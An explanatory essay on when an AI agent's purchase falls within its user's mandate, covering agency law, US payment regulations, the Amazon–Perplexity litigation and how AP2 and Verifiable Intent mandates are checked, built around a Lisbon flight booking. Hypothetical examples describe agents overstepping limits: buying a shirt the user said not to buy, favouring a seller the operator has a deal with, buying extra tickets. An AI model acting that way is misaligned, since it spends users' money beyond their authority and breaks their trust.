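# Judging whether an agent's action fell within its principal's mandate

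## What a mandate is and how an action can fall outside it

A mandate is what one person has asked another to do on their behalf, along with whatever they have conveyed about the task's limits and purpose. Couriers, stockbrokers and purchasing managers all work under one. When something they do turns out badly, someone has to decide whether the mandate covered it, because that often determines who bears the loss. A client who authorised a bad purchase normally bears the loss, while one who didn't may be able to recover it from whoever made the purchase.

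Agency law deals with this question. It developed around human agents, and software has now begun to do some of the same work. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a real case in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Whether someone who wants eggs has authorised that purchase is a question about the mandate. *The Next AI Frontier*, a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine on purchases by AI, says that no court had applied agency law to an autonomous AI system by October 2025. The note still treats the scope of the agent's authority as a threshold question in a dispute.

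### The parties and the record

An agent is whoever or whatever acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. An AI agent is software in that role. The usual American definitions come from the third Restatement of Agency, a summary of the common law that is not a statute but that courts often follow. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal shows assent that another person shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that other person consents. Software has no legal personality and does not consent, so the definition fits an AI agent only by analogy. An AI agent also has an operator, the company that provides and runs it, such as a travel firm whose app includes a booking agent.

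"Mandate" here covers both what the principal says and what the context supplies. In an example from Davis Wright Tremaine, a user asks for a weekend in Miami for under $700, "at that hotel I stayed at last time". The user states the price limit, but the agent has to find the hotel's name in the user's booking history. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that act for people, uses the word more narrowly, for the record of what the agent may do: its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. That record is part of the mandate in the wider sense, and disputes tend to arise over the rest. The paper also notes that the agent has to translate the mandate into its own intentions and policies, and that delegation can fail at this early point.

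Payment systems need tighter mandates. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, is an open protocol for purchases by AI agents. Its mandates are cryptographically signed records of part of what the user wants. When the user will not be there to approve the final purchase, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works roughly as follows. The agent lists constraints, which are machine-checkable limits such as a maximum price, and the user approves the list on a screen that no language model controls. The agent then assembles a specific purchase, signs it with its own key and sends the records of the approved constraints and the purchase to the seller, whose code checks the purchase against each constraint. AP2's *Glossary* calls the first record an open mandate, the second a closed mandate and the operator the "agent provider". Anyone who runs such a check before letting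 an action through is a verifier.

A dispute body, which may be a card network, an arbitrator, an ombudsman or a court, decides after the event and can look at things a verifier never sees, such as the user's calendar. Under AP2, the signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification doesn't cover how to decide it.

### Authority

Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to it that the principal wants it to act that way. Actual authority therefore does not depend on whether the principal later regrets the action, or on wishes the agent could not reasonably have inferred.

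Actual authority can be express or implied. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a free law textbook, gives the example of a courier whose principal tells them to drive a package across the country. The courier has express authority to make the drive. They also have implied authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to it, such as buying petrol on the principal's behalf, even if nobody mentioned petrol. They may not buy a games console, because no reasonable person would think that incidental to delivering a package.

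Implied authority can leave the agent a fair amount of choice. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day and will spend up to $100. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75. An agent who has doubts about the Postal Service and pays $95 for UPS is probably within its authority. An agent who pays $150 is probably not, and a human agent might then owe the principal the extra $50.

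An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose the courier's employer once told an electronics shop that the courier buys on the firm's account, and the courier later charges a console to it. The courier had no actual authority to do so, but the shop can probably hold the employer to the sale.

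The Restatement treats apparent authority as separate from actual authority, and the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. If the employer dismisses the courier on Monday and tells nobody else, the shop may still be entitled to rely on a purchase the courier makes on Tuesday, although the courier no longer has actual authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI, uses the other common name, ostensible authority, and also requires that the third party relied on the principal's representation. The Restatement's definition requires only a reasonable belief that the agent has authority, traceable to the principal's words or conduct.

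A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) quotes the definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which then takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes it as a unilateral expression of assent by the principal. The principal need not announce it. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification*, a person who knows of an obligation that someone else incurred on their behalf, and accepts the benefit, has tacitly ratified it. An employer who discovers the console on the account and installs it in the staff room has very likely ratified the purchase in this way.

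But ratification depends on what the principal knew or had reason to investigate. In the Ninth Circuit case, a marketing firm had sent an unlawful text message, and one of the defendants had an agency relationship with the firm. The court still found no ratification, because that defendant did not know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to look into it. This could be a real limit for an AI agent that makes dozens of small purchases a week, since a user who never opens the statements has not obviously accepted the purchases on them. Even when ratification occurs, it changes who is bound but does not show that the act was within the mandate when the agent did it.

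### The flight to Lisbon

A user tells an AI agent, "Get me to the Lisbon conference, 14–16 May, flight under 400 euros." The operator's form records this as three constraints: destination Lisbon, travel date 14–16 May, and price at most 400 euros. The agent books a non-refundable flight for 389 euros that lands at 13:00 on 14 May. The booking meets all three constraints, but the trip is useless because the user is due to speak at 10:00 that day. The talk was in the calendar, which the agent could read, and a flight on the evening of 13 May was available for 396 euros.

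(The example needs an airline that accepts bookings from AI agents, which not all do: United is restricting them, as Campbell (2026), in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, reported.)

The form differs from the user's request in several ways. In the user's sentence, the dates come right next to the word "conference" and are most naturally read as the dates of the conference. The form treats them as travel dates, which rules out the evening flight on 13 May, so a verifier would have rejected the booking the user needed. The form also leaves out the conference and mentions only the city. A flight that landed at 23:30 on 16 May, after the conference was over, would have passed all three checks. The price limit also changed slightly, from "under 400" to "at most 400".

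AP2's specification describes constraints as a way for the verifier to confirm that a purchase matches the user's intent. It leaves out of scope how the agent works out what task the user wants done. The error in the Lisbon case occurs in that step, and the verifier confirms only that the purchase matches the form.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested for failures of this sort by giving 16 language models 205 simulated phone tasks in which a simple request carried an unstated requirement that the agent could have discovered by looking. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. This result does not measure how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, the models all came out in 2025, and the agents could not ask the user anything. The pattern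 of failure is more useful than the percentage. One recurring fault was acting on the information at hand without checking the surrounding context, such as conflicts in the calendar. Successful runs tended to begin with a query, such as checking the calendar before setting a reminder.

### Four cases

An action can follow or violate the wording of a mandate, and either way it can serve or defeat the mandate's purpose. The table sorts four flight bookings by whether they meet the form's constraints and whether the user arrives in time to speak. The first two flights were invented for comparison.

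| Booking | Constraints on the form | User arrives for the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Lands 07:30 on 14 May, 380 euros | All pass | Yes |
| Lands 20:00 on 14 May, 620 euros | Price fails | No |
| Lands 13:00 on 14 May, 389 euros (the actual booking) | All pass | No |
| Evening of 13 May, 396 euros | Date fails | Yes |

The 07:30 flight is inside both the words and the purpose, and the 620-euro flight is outside both. Neither needs much judgement.

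The actual booking fits the words of the mandate but not its purpose, so whether it was within the mandate depends on how the mandate is read. A literal reading uses only the ordinary meaning of the words, and on that reading the agent followed the instructions on the form. A purposive reading also considers the aim the words were evidently meant to serve, and a flight that lands three hours after the talk begins does not serve it. Carelessness probably explains the Lisbon case, but other causes can produce the same result. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that looks for an item under $500, finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because its operator has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, but a human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty.

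The evening flight on 13 May serves the purpose but falls outside the words, if the words that count are those on the form. If they are the user's own sentence, the flight probably fits both the words and the purpose, since the user never said to travel on the 14th. So a judge has to decide which words count before sorting an action into any of the four cases.

In a clearer example, the only flight that arrives in time costs 405 euros. Most users would presumably want it, but implied authority exists to fill gaps in the instructions, and the user gave a price limit. The Restatement requires an agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions and to stay within its actual authority, and people set a price limit partly so that nobody will guess how flexible it is. If the agent can ask the user before booking, it should. The 396-euro flight raises a milder version of the same problem, because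 it arrives the night before and the user did not mention paying for a hotel room. The hotel expense looks more like the courier's petrol, though.

An action can also fall outside a mandate because the mandate has ended. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when the principal revokes it and the agent has notice, or when new circumstances should reasonably lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If the organisers cancel the conference on 1 May and their email reaches an inbox that the agent monitors, a flight booked on 2 May may well be unauthorised, even though nobody has changed the form and the booking still meets every constraint. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

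### The questions in order

Taking the questions in a fixed order can save effort, because an early answer may make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if the airline demands payment and the user's own conduct led it to believe that the agent was authorized to book, apparent authority may settle the claim without any need to consider the talk.

1. Who is in dispute with whom, and has the principal ratified the act since? The user's complaint against the operator and the airline's claim against the user can have different answers on the same facts.
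2. Did the action satisfy the constraints in any signed mandate, and how much does that prove?
3. What had the principal told the agent, and what else did the agent have access to? For Lisbon that means the sentence, the form and the calendar.
4. Do the words have more than one reasonable meaning, and did the agent act on one of them? Section 2.02 of the Restatement contains the main rule.
5. If the words cover the action, did it defeat a purpose that the agent could have recognised?
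6. Whose reading sets the standard? It could be that of a reasonable person in the agent's position, or that of a reference model, a language model whose interpretation serves as the yardstick. The choice depends partly on how people and models in fact read instructions.
7. If the meaning is still uncertain, who chose the words? The user composed the sentence about Lisbon, but the operator designed the form.
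8. How many of these questions can this particular decision-maker answer? A seller's verifier under AP2 receives only the parts of the signed mandate that it needs for its check, so it cannot get past the second. A court can work through the whole list, months later and at some expense.

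## First step: settle who is disputing with whom

The Lisbon booking could lead to several disputes. The user may want the operator to reimburse the 389 euros, the airline may insist on keeping them, and the user's bank may refuse to reverse the payment. The airline might also object that it never agreed to deal with an AI agent. Each dispute raises the question of whether someone authorised the booking, but the test differs. The user can lose against the airline and the bank and still have a good claim against the operator.

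### The user and the operator

Between a principal and an agent, the test is actual authority, and what a third party believed is irrelevant. If the electronics shop makes the courier's employer pay for the games console, the employer can try to recover the money from the courier, because the courier had no reason to think the employer wanted one.

When the agent is software, it is less obvious whom the user should pursue, since a program cannot owe anyone money. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that the provider behind the code holds the delegated authority and can exceed it, so the ordinary rules on an agent's scope and loyalty apply to the provider. The provider would presumably reply that it only supplies a tool and that its terms of service determine what it owes.

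American payments legislation does not settle the matter. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's note to clients, leaves disputes between users and platforms to common-law principles, applied case by case, depending on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that matches every preference the user selected but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition of the request. The Lisbon complaint is similar, except that the decisive fact was in a calendar the agent could read.

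### The user and the merchant

In a dispute between a principal and a merchant, apparent authority is enough to bind the principal. The merchant's belief that the agent has authority must be reasonable and must come from something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) illustrates both conditions with a petrol station. Richard has authorised his employee Paul to sell petrol but not car-care products, yet he tells a customer that Paul can help her with anything she needs. If Paul then sells her two air fresheners, Richard probably has to honour the sale, because his remark led her to believe Paul could sell them. He probably would not have to honour a sale of the station and its land, since she could not reasonably take the remark that far.

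Jake doesn't work at the station but bought one of its uniforms online. He walks in wearing it and agrees to sell a customer some air fresheners. The customer reasonably believes Jake has authority, but Richard did nothing to cause that belief, so the sale does not bind him.

An AI agent can look a lot like Jake. In many purchases, the user never communicates with the merchant. The operator's platform contacts the merchant, names the user, states that it acts for them and supplies the payment details. An agent cannot create its own apparent authority, so these statements should not bind the user by themselves, however well known the platform is. To establish apparent authority, the merchant has to point to something the user did.

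It might be enough that the user linked their airline account to the agent, or paid for earlier bookings of the same kind without complaint. It might also be enough that they accepted terms under which the operator tells merchants it acts for the user, since this arguably makes the operator's statement the user's own, at least within the scope of those terms. A card number is weaker evidence, because a thief can supply one too.

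A signed mandate like those AP2 uses is probably the best evidence a merchant could have, because the user approved its contents. But it also limits what the merchant can reasonably believe. If the airline had seen a limit of 400 euros and sold the agent a seat for 620, it could hardly claim to have thought the user had agreed. But the 389-euro booking fits everything on the form, which does not mention a talk, and the airline had no access to the calendar. The operator's poor drafting therefore does not make the airline's belief unreasonable.

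Apparent authority also requires the merchant to know that it is dealing with an agent, and merchants do not always know this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon complains that Muse, Meta's AI assistant, does not identify itself while browsing. A merchant that thinks the customer is placing the order directly has no belief about anybody's authority. It would do better to argue that the customer made the purchase personally, using software as an instrument, or that the terms of the customer's account cover whatever happens on it.

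If the agent had neither kind of authority and nobody ratifies the purchase, the merchant may still have a claim against the agent. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, someone who purports to contract for a principal impliedly warrants that they have the power to do so. If the agent is software, the claim would presumably be against its operator. Large merchants can also use contracts to shift the risk of authorisation disputes to the platform, as Goodwin notes, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

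### Two sets of model rules for surprising actions

Two international texts avoid some of these difficulties by starting from the use of the system. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, is a template that states can enact. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing the actions of an automated system. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, so the merchant does not need to find a remark like Richard's.

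Article 8 then makes an exception for unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. Both conditions would be met if the agent had booked forty seats on the same flight for one traveller, because the user could not have expected that and the airline ought to have noticed. The actual booking does not meet the second condition. An airline that did not know about the talk would see nothing unusual in a 13:00 arrival, so the user would remain bound even if the agent's choice came as a surprise.

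In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for law reform, published model rules on digital assistants that consumers use to make contracts. These rules also begin by attributing the assistant's acts to the consumer, but they cover the assistant's supplier too, including the consumer's control over settings and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. UNCITRAL's exception applies after a surprising action and depends on what the other contracting party could have known, while the Institute's rules on suppliers are meant partly to make such surprises rarer. The Institute's approach is more promising for the Lisbon user, because the airline did nothing wrong and the fault lies in how the operator's form recorded the request.

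### The payer and the bank

Whether a bank must return the money is a separate question, and in the United States the answer depends on the method of payment.

Regulation E governs debit card payments and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. The text on the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes any transfer by a person to whom the consumer furnished the "access device", unless the consumer has notified the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. This exclusion may count against a user whose agent went too far. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access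 that the consumer may use to initiate transfers.

A user who gives an AI agent their debit card details therefore probably can't dispute its purchases with the bank as unauthorised. "Person" in the regulation covers individuals and organisations but not software. So either the operator initiated the transfer, using an access device the user had furnished, or the user initiated it through a tool, in which case nobody else did. The transfer is authorised in both cases. Withdrawing permission works only if the notice reaches the bank, so telling the operator is not enough.

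The exclusion arguably does not apply when the agent pays with a token that only the agent can use. The definition of an access device refers to means that the consumer may use, and such a token fits it less neatly. If the token falls outside the definition, and so outside the exclusion, actual authority matters again.

If a criminal obtains a user's login details in a data breach and uses them to send money, the transfer is unauthorised under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. The same presumably applies if the criminal tricks an AI agent into revealing the details and then uses them. It is less clear whether it applies if the criminal tricks the agent into making the payment.

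Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, defines authority more widely. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), use of a card is unauthorised only if the user has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. The cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is normally at most $50. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1026.12*, state or other applicable law determines whether authority exists, so the rules of agency law apply here too.

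The commentary also deals with a person who exceeds the authority they had. A cardholder who gives a relative or colleague a card and permission to use it is liable if that person overspends, unless the cardholder has already told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. An AI agent that oversteps its instructions looks much like the colleague. Under a different comment, a cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders goods online with just the card number. A user who asked an agent for a flight to Lisbon would have trouble relying on that comment, because they gave the agent at least some authority.

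Paying the bill can create authority too. In a decision published on FindLaw, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered an employee named Moore who ran up charges on her firm's American Express card. Both sides agreed that she had neither actual nor implied authority to use it. The court held that the firm had given her apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills without protest, since American Express could reasonably conclude that the firm approved. This should worry anyone whose AI agent makes many small purchases. Paying the statements unread may not ratify the purchases on them, but it may give the agent apparent authority to make the next month's.

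Credit cards do offer a second way out. As Goodwin explains, a consumer can dispute a purchase of goods or services that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. The Lisbon user would struggle to use this, because the airline is offering exactly the flight that the agent booked. Some issuers go further than the law requires. American Express was the only credit card provider with protection against mistaken AI purchases in November 2026, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*

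Wire transfers and commercial payment orders fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which every state has adopted in substantially the same form. A bank and its customer may agree on a security procedure for verifying payment orders. Under section 4A-202, if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows both it and any written restrictions from the customer in good faith, the order counts as the customer's even if no one authorised it.

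Section 4A-203 makes an exception for a customer who can prove that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payment orders or the security procedure, nor from anyone who got access through a source the customer controlled. This helps a company whose bank's systems were hacked, but does little for one that gave its AI agent the credentials and told it to pay invoices. If the agent pays $50,000 on an invoice for $5,000 and the order passes the agreed procedure, the company probably has to seek the difference from the payee or the operator.

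So the three regimes have different wording but treat an overreaching agent in much the same way. A payer who has handed over the means of payment will usually lose to the bank, even if the agent ignored an express instruction. A bank's decision that a payment was authorised is therefore poor evidence that it was within the mandate. (Who ought to bear these losses is a separate question, which depends partly on who can prevent them.)

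### Ratification

Any of these answers may change if the principal ratifies the act, but the agent's notification may omit facts the principal must know to ratify it. If the agent's message reads "Lisbon flight booked, 389 euros" and the user replies "great", the user has approved the price and the destination, but has not knowingly approved an arrival three hours after their talk begins. An airline or operator that relies on the reply would have to show that the user knew the arrival time, or knew enough to realise they should check it.

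Keeping the goods can also ratify a purchase, but how much it proves depends on what the principal knew and could have done. Someone who finds that their agent bought the wrong coffee machine has accepted it if they make coffee with it every morning for a month, but not if they leave it in its box while arguing with the seller about a return. A non-refundable ticket sitting in an inbox isn't much of a benefit, so the Lisbon user does not ratify the purchase merely by having the ticket, though they would by flying on it.

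The benefit also matters in a dispute with the bank, because under Regulations E and Z a payment that benefits the account holder is not unauthorised. A user who keeps the coffee machine has probably given up the argument that the payment was unauthorised, as well as the argument against the seller.

A principal must adopt the whole transaction or none of it. If the agent booked a return ticket, the user cannot adopt the outward flight and reject the flight home.

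The principal also cannot wait to see how things turn out before objecting. Suppose a user asks for one concert ticket and the agent buys three, at 200 euros each. The user notices and says nothing. If the resale price rises to 300 euros, the user sells the two extra tickets and keeps the 200-euro profit. If it falls to 50 euros, the user says the agent had no authority to buy them and asks the operator to pay. Waiting would let the user keep any gain and leave any loss to the agent's side. For this reason, a principal who knows the facts and fails to object within a reasonable time may have ratified by silence, an argument that brokers often make about trades in a customer's account.

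Ratification normally also ends the principal's complaint that the agent exceeded its authority. But under section 4.02 of the Restatement, an agent cannot rely on a ratification that the principal made to avoid a loss. The Lisbon user may well need this exception. Having missed the talk, they might still take the flight, because the conference runs for two more days and the fare is lost either way. Taking the flight would settle matters with the airline, but it should not stop the user from claiming against the operator for losses caused by the late arrival, because they would have taken it only to limit those losses.

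### When the third party never agreed

A user can authorise an agent to act for them, but cannot consent on behalf of the website where it acts. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, is the main American case on this so far. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account when the user tells it to. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute.

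In March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The users had given permission, but the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon itself had refused. The court relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which users' consent did not allow an outside company to keep using Facebook's computers once Facebook had revoked its permission. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), stays pending the appeal kept the injunction from ever taking effect.

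The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) details the court's reasoning, which depends on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but do not contact Amazon's servers directly. The statute applies to a person who accesses a computer. The assistant is a tool and not a person, so the judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant's help.

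The court thus avoided deciding whether the user's permission could override Amazon's refusal. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) stresses that the court limited its holding to "access" under the statute on the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

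Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin describes both that complaint and the block Amazon had just placed on Muse as resting more on contract law than on hacking law. The pop-up shown to Muse users cited Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

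Wu thinks where the software runs is a poor basis for a lasting rule, since many agents now run on the provider's own machines. He would presume that an agent on the user's errand inherits the user's right of access, unless the website shows that the provider was using the session for its own ends. That would at least make the hacking question depend on something like the mandate. But the website never sees the user's instruction, and Wu accepts that it may have to infer the errand from traffic to its own servers and from disclosure in court. His presumption also does not affect contract claims. A website could still close the accounts of users who send agents against its terms, although Wu finds nothing in the record suggesting that Amazon has done this to anyone using Perplexity's assistant.

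An agent can book a flight within the user's mandate and still breach the airline's terms. Even if the airline allows AI agents, the user may not have wanted that flight.

### The Lisbon booking, pair by pair

The table applies if the user has not ratified the booking, the airline saw the signed mandate and the payment came from an American account. The commercial transfer is a variation in which the user's employer pays.

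| Parties | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| User and operator | Actual authority | Open: the form's constraints pass, but the agent could read the calendar |
| User and airline | Actual or apparent authority | The user is bound, because nothing told the airline about the talk |
| User and bank, debit card | Regulation E: did the user furnish the access device? | Authorised |
| User and issuer, credit card | Regulation Z: actual, implied or apparent authority | Probably authorised |
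| Employer and bank, commercial transfer | UCC Article 4A: did the bank follow the agreed security procedure? | The employer is bound if it did |
| Airline and operator | Warranty of authority, and the airline's own terms | No claim over authority if the user is bound; a possible claim if the terms bar AI agents |

The calendar affects only the first result. An airline employee handling the user's complaint has no reason to ask about it, and the bank would reach the same answer even if the flight had landed a week late. The operator can't dismiss it as easily, because its agent had access to the calendar when it chose the flight.

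## What automatic checks decide before an action goes through

Programs compared the Lisbon booking with the signed mandates and let it through without anyone at the airline reading it first. The operator will probably rely on that result if the user complains, so it matters what the programs compared.

AP2's documentation describes each step of such a check. Google published version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. According to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, a key addition was support for purchases an agent completes while the user is away. Version 0.2 was still the latest in late August 2026, when *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* listed two FIDO working groups as responsible for further standardisation.

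### How AP2 checks a purchase

AP2 uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the credential provider checks it. (A credential provider is a company that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet.) Both start out open, as lists of constraints, and the agent later closes them around one order. When the user is away, the process goes roughly like this:

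1. The agent drafts the two open mandates, and the user approves them on screen, for example with a fingerprint.
2. The software behind the screen signs the open mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent chooses a product, and the merchant sends it a signed record of the order.
4. The agent writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record.
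5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates and, if they pass, issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandates and starts the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, each with a hash of the closed mandate it refers to.

The credential provider and the merchant follow the same procedure. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a verifier first confirms the chain of signatures. It then confirms that the agent has not changed any value the open mandate fixed, and checks the closed mandate against each constraint. These checks must run in deterministic code (code that always gives the same output for the same input), even if the merchant uses a language model to communicate with the agent.

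A constraint that the verifier does not recognise counts as a failure. The verifier can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished order in person. The agent also gets a receipt for each rejection, and AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until it has that receipt, because otherwise it could buy the same thing from two merchants.

### The constraints in AP2 and Verifiable Intent

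In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a similar format it developed with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. The FIDO Alliance says it contains the user's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) introduces a draft specification whose format has three layers when the agent acts alone. First, a credential provider issues the user a credential that lasts about a year. The user then signs a set of constraints that last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the details of one purchase, and that signature expires after about five minutes.

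AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two types of constraint on what the agent buys, and its *Payment Mandate* defines eight on how the agent pays. For Verifiable Intent, the table lists the eight types in Revka (2026), an independent implementation whose code mirrors the specification's types. Mastercard's introduction mentions an example script that covers "All 5 constraint types", so the count may have changed between drafts.

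| Constraint | What has to be true | AP2 | Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The seller is on the approved list | Yes | Yes |
| Line items | The products and quantities match the approved list | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed payees | The recipient of the money is on the approved list | Yes | Yes |
| Amount | The price is within a range, in the right currency | Yes | Yes |
| Budget | This payment and earlier ones stay under a total | Yes | Yes |
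| Agent recurrence | The agent repeats the purchase no more often than agreed | Yes | Yes |
| Reference | The payment belongs to the linked checkout mandate | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant recurrence | Repeat payments run by the merchant follow a schedule | No | Yes |
| Payment instruments | The card or account is on the approved list | Yes | No (the mandate fixes one) |
| Payment initiation providers | The firm that starts the payment is on the approved list | Yes | No |
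| Execution date | The payment happens within a set period | Yes | No |

Most of these checks are simple comparisons, but matching line items is harder. Suppose one line of the user's list accepts red or blue shoes and another accepts only red, and the basket contains a red pair and a blue pair. A program that assigned the red pair to the first line would find no match for the second and reject a correct order.

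AP2 suggests treating the comparison between the user's approved list and the basket as a maximum-flow problem. The program connects each line of the list to the products it accepts, with the quantities as capacities, and computes the largest flow that can pass from the list to the basket. The order passes only if that flow equals both the total quantity on the list and the total in the basket, which means no items are missing or extra. An order for three concert tickets would fail this check if the user had approved only one.

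The program compares product IDs, though, not descriptions. If the merchant has filed the blue shoes under the red pair's ID, the order passes and the wrong shoes arrive. Mastercard likewise treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as background information that the format does not enforce.

### Running the Lisbon booking

The operator's form had three constraints, and AP2 has a ready-made type for only one of them, the price. The execution date limits when the payment goes through, not when the user travels, and no type covers a destination or an arrival time. The agent could have searched for flights first and listed the acceptable ones by ID as line items. To use the constraints on the form, the operator and the airline would both have to support two extra types. AP2 allows anyone to define a new type by giving it a unique name, a data format and an evaluation algorithm. If they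 had done that, the results would be:

| Constraint | Verifier | Booking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination is Lisbon | Airline | Lisbon | Pass |
| Travel date is 14–16 May | Airline | 14 May | Pass |
| Price is at most 400 euros | Credential provider | 389 euros | Pass |

The price check runs in cents, so the program confirms that 38,900 is no more than 40,000 and that both amounts are in euros. An operator who wanted to preserve the user's "under 400" could have set the limit at 39,999. (AP2's documentation is slightly inconsistent here. It defines the limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. An operator who followed that example and entered 400.00 might find that the agent can't spend more than four euros.)

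The mandates would probably also include a reference constraint, which would pass because the payment and the checkout mandate belong to the same order. The airline would not normally receive the price limit unless it processes its own payments.

None of the verifiers made a mistake, and a different airline and credential provider would have accepted the same booking. The result might have been different if the user had been present, because AP2 would then have shown them the finished order instead of a list of constraints. They might well have noticed the 13:00 arrival if the order included it.

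### What a pass proves

A pass is good evidence that the holder of a particular key signed the open mandate, that the authorised agent signed the closed one, and that nobody altered either record afterwards. It also shows that the purchase stayed within the listed limits.

Checking for a signed mandate is enough to settle some disputes. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using account access the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer cannot know that this task excluded buying. If the retailer had required a signed mandate for the purchase, the agent would have had none to present.

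AP2 allows an open mandate to be signed in two ways, so it helps to check whose key was used. The user can approve the mandate with a credential from an outside issuer that the verifier trusts, or the operator can sign with its own key, in which case the verifier trusts the operator to have obtained the user's consent. AP2's worked example of a checkout uses an operator's key. So if the user and the operator disagree about what the user approved, the only signature on the open mandate may be the operator's.

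An action can pass the checks even if the limits don't capture what the user was trying to do. Mastercard says its format provides evidence that an agent acted within the scope the user delegated. For Lisbon, that is true only if the scope is only the three lines on the form. The user did approve those lines, and AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, which counts somewhat in the operator's favour. But someone who just asked for a flight to a conference could easily approve the travel dates without noticing that they rule out arriving the night before.

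Revka includes an optional summary of the user's prompt in the open checkout mandate. The summary is not a constraint, so one such as "flight to Lisbon for the conference" would not have stopped the booking, but a dispute body could use it later.

AP2's own rules for disputes do not go much further than the original check. Whoever verifies the records must:

- repeat the merchant's checks on the checkout mandate;
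- recompute the hash of the order from the order itself;
- verify the payment mandate against that hash;
- confirm that each receipt contains the hash of the right closed mandate.

If everything matches, the records are evidence of what the user and each company saw. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent specifies how to decide the dispute. AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep the records or how a user can obtain them. In the Lisbon case every hash would match, and the dispute body would have an authentic copy of a form that doesn't mention the conference.

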